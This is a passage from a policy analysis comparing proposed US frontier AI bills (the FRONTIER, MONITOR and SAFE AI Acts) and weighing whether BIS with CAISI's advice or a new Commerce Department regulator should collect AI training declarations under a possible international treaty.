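But the reports would come too late, because the developer in Texas could train a model for months without telling the Under Secretary, as long as nothing went badly wrong and the developer found no catastrophic risk. The bill also allows the Under Secretary to raise its reporting threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the bill before the Under Secretary could adopt the draft treaty's threshold, which is 10,000 times lower.

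Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three frontier AI bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, who led the earlier version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

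#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The application could include test results and perhaps the compute used in training, as an export licence application can. But approval would come after most of the training, and a company that never released a model would not have to apply unless the rules also covered internal models. Private verification organisations would carry out the assessments under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

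The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

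Its most useful provision for a treaty would let CAISI make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The most obvious input is computing power. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on compute without knowing how much a company used, so it would have good reason to demand most of the second part of the declaration. An on-site evaluator would also be more likely to notice a run that the company had left out.

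This would turn CAISI into a regulator and could damage the relations with developers that NIST has long tried to protect. Most of the Act would also start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could receive declarations if Congress told it to. None of their published descriptions mentions sending reports to an international body. Obernolte's CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, addresses sharing abroad but rules out sharing with China. Congress would probably have to add the treaty provisions to whichever bill it chose.

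Other proposals come closer to covering parts of the declaration. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee models, chips and cloud computing, a wider scope than the FRONTIER Act's. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 plan includes American-led global cooperation on safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026), but common standards alone do not require countries to report to each other.

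The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research is done by AI systems. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. American monitoring could supply evidence for such an effort, but the government would still need authority to share it.

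Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. That would improve the prospects of any of these bills that members have to reintroduce in January, although the President could still veto them.

### BIS or a new regulator

Congress could have BIS collect the declarations with CAISI as its technical adviser, or give the whole task to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under either arrangement, the State Department would deal with the treaty body.

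BIS has the advantage of already handling chemical and nuclear declarations, including the trade secrets and inspections that come with them. Most of the AI declaration consists of counts, dates and locations, which BIS could compare with its records of chip exports and overseas data centres. CAISI could choose the required tests and check that developers' scores were plausible.

The arrangement could damage CAISI's voluntary work, however. If CAISI helped BIS find false declarations, developers might stop lending it models with the safeguards removed. Congress could reduce this risk by letting CAISI analyse what companies had to report but forbidding it to pass on what they had shown it voluntarily, much as H.R. 9363 would. But CAISI staff who knew from a voluntary test that a declaration was wrong would then be forbidden to tell BIS.

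BIS would also need more people who understand AI training. In the first five years of the chemical declaration system, about 640 sites had to file declarations. A threshold of 10^22 operations for AI declarations could cover several times as many organisations, and their activities would change far more often than those of a chemical plant.

A new regulator could hire specifically for this work. It would see training plans, incident reports and audits together, so it might notice if a company reported a dangerous capability in a model the company had never declared. It would focus mainly on domestic training from the start, whereas BIS has spent most of its history on exports. It would also be better placed to administer a treaty that required approval for large training runs, because the agency in charge would have to judge each application on technical grounds.

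Congress would first have to create the office, though. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for establishing the new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, while requiring that official to issue several sets of rules within 180 days. The White House may also resist. In its March 2026 national policy framework, it said that Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The administration has since become more willing to intervene, but it has not clearly abandoned that position.

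Capacity is a problem for either design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring developers to get an assessment before release would be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Other governments would have another reason to prefer official testers, since they could hold the United States responsible for a false result.

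Private auditors could still help verify declarations. Six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A statute could require the auditors to confirm the figures on chips and training runs and send the government a signed copy.

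If a treaty required only declarations, BIS with CAISI's advice seems the better choice, because it could start sooner and Congress would have less to set up. The case for a new regulator would be much stronger if the treaty banned some training or required permission for it. It would be stronger still if Congress had already created a regulator under the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Act, since developers would otherwise report the same training runs to two offices. BIS could then collect declarations only from chip owners and cloud companies that the regulator did not supervise, as it already does from nuclear sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license.

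Congress should name its preferred agency in the statute to avoid another dispute like the one between the State and Commerce Departments over the chemical declarations.
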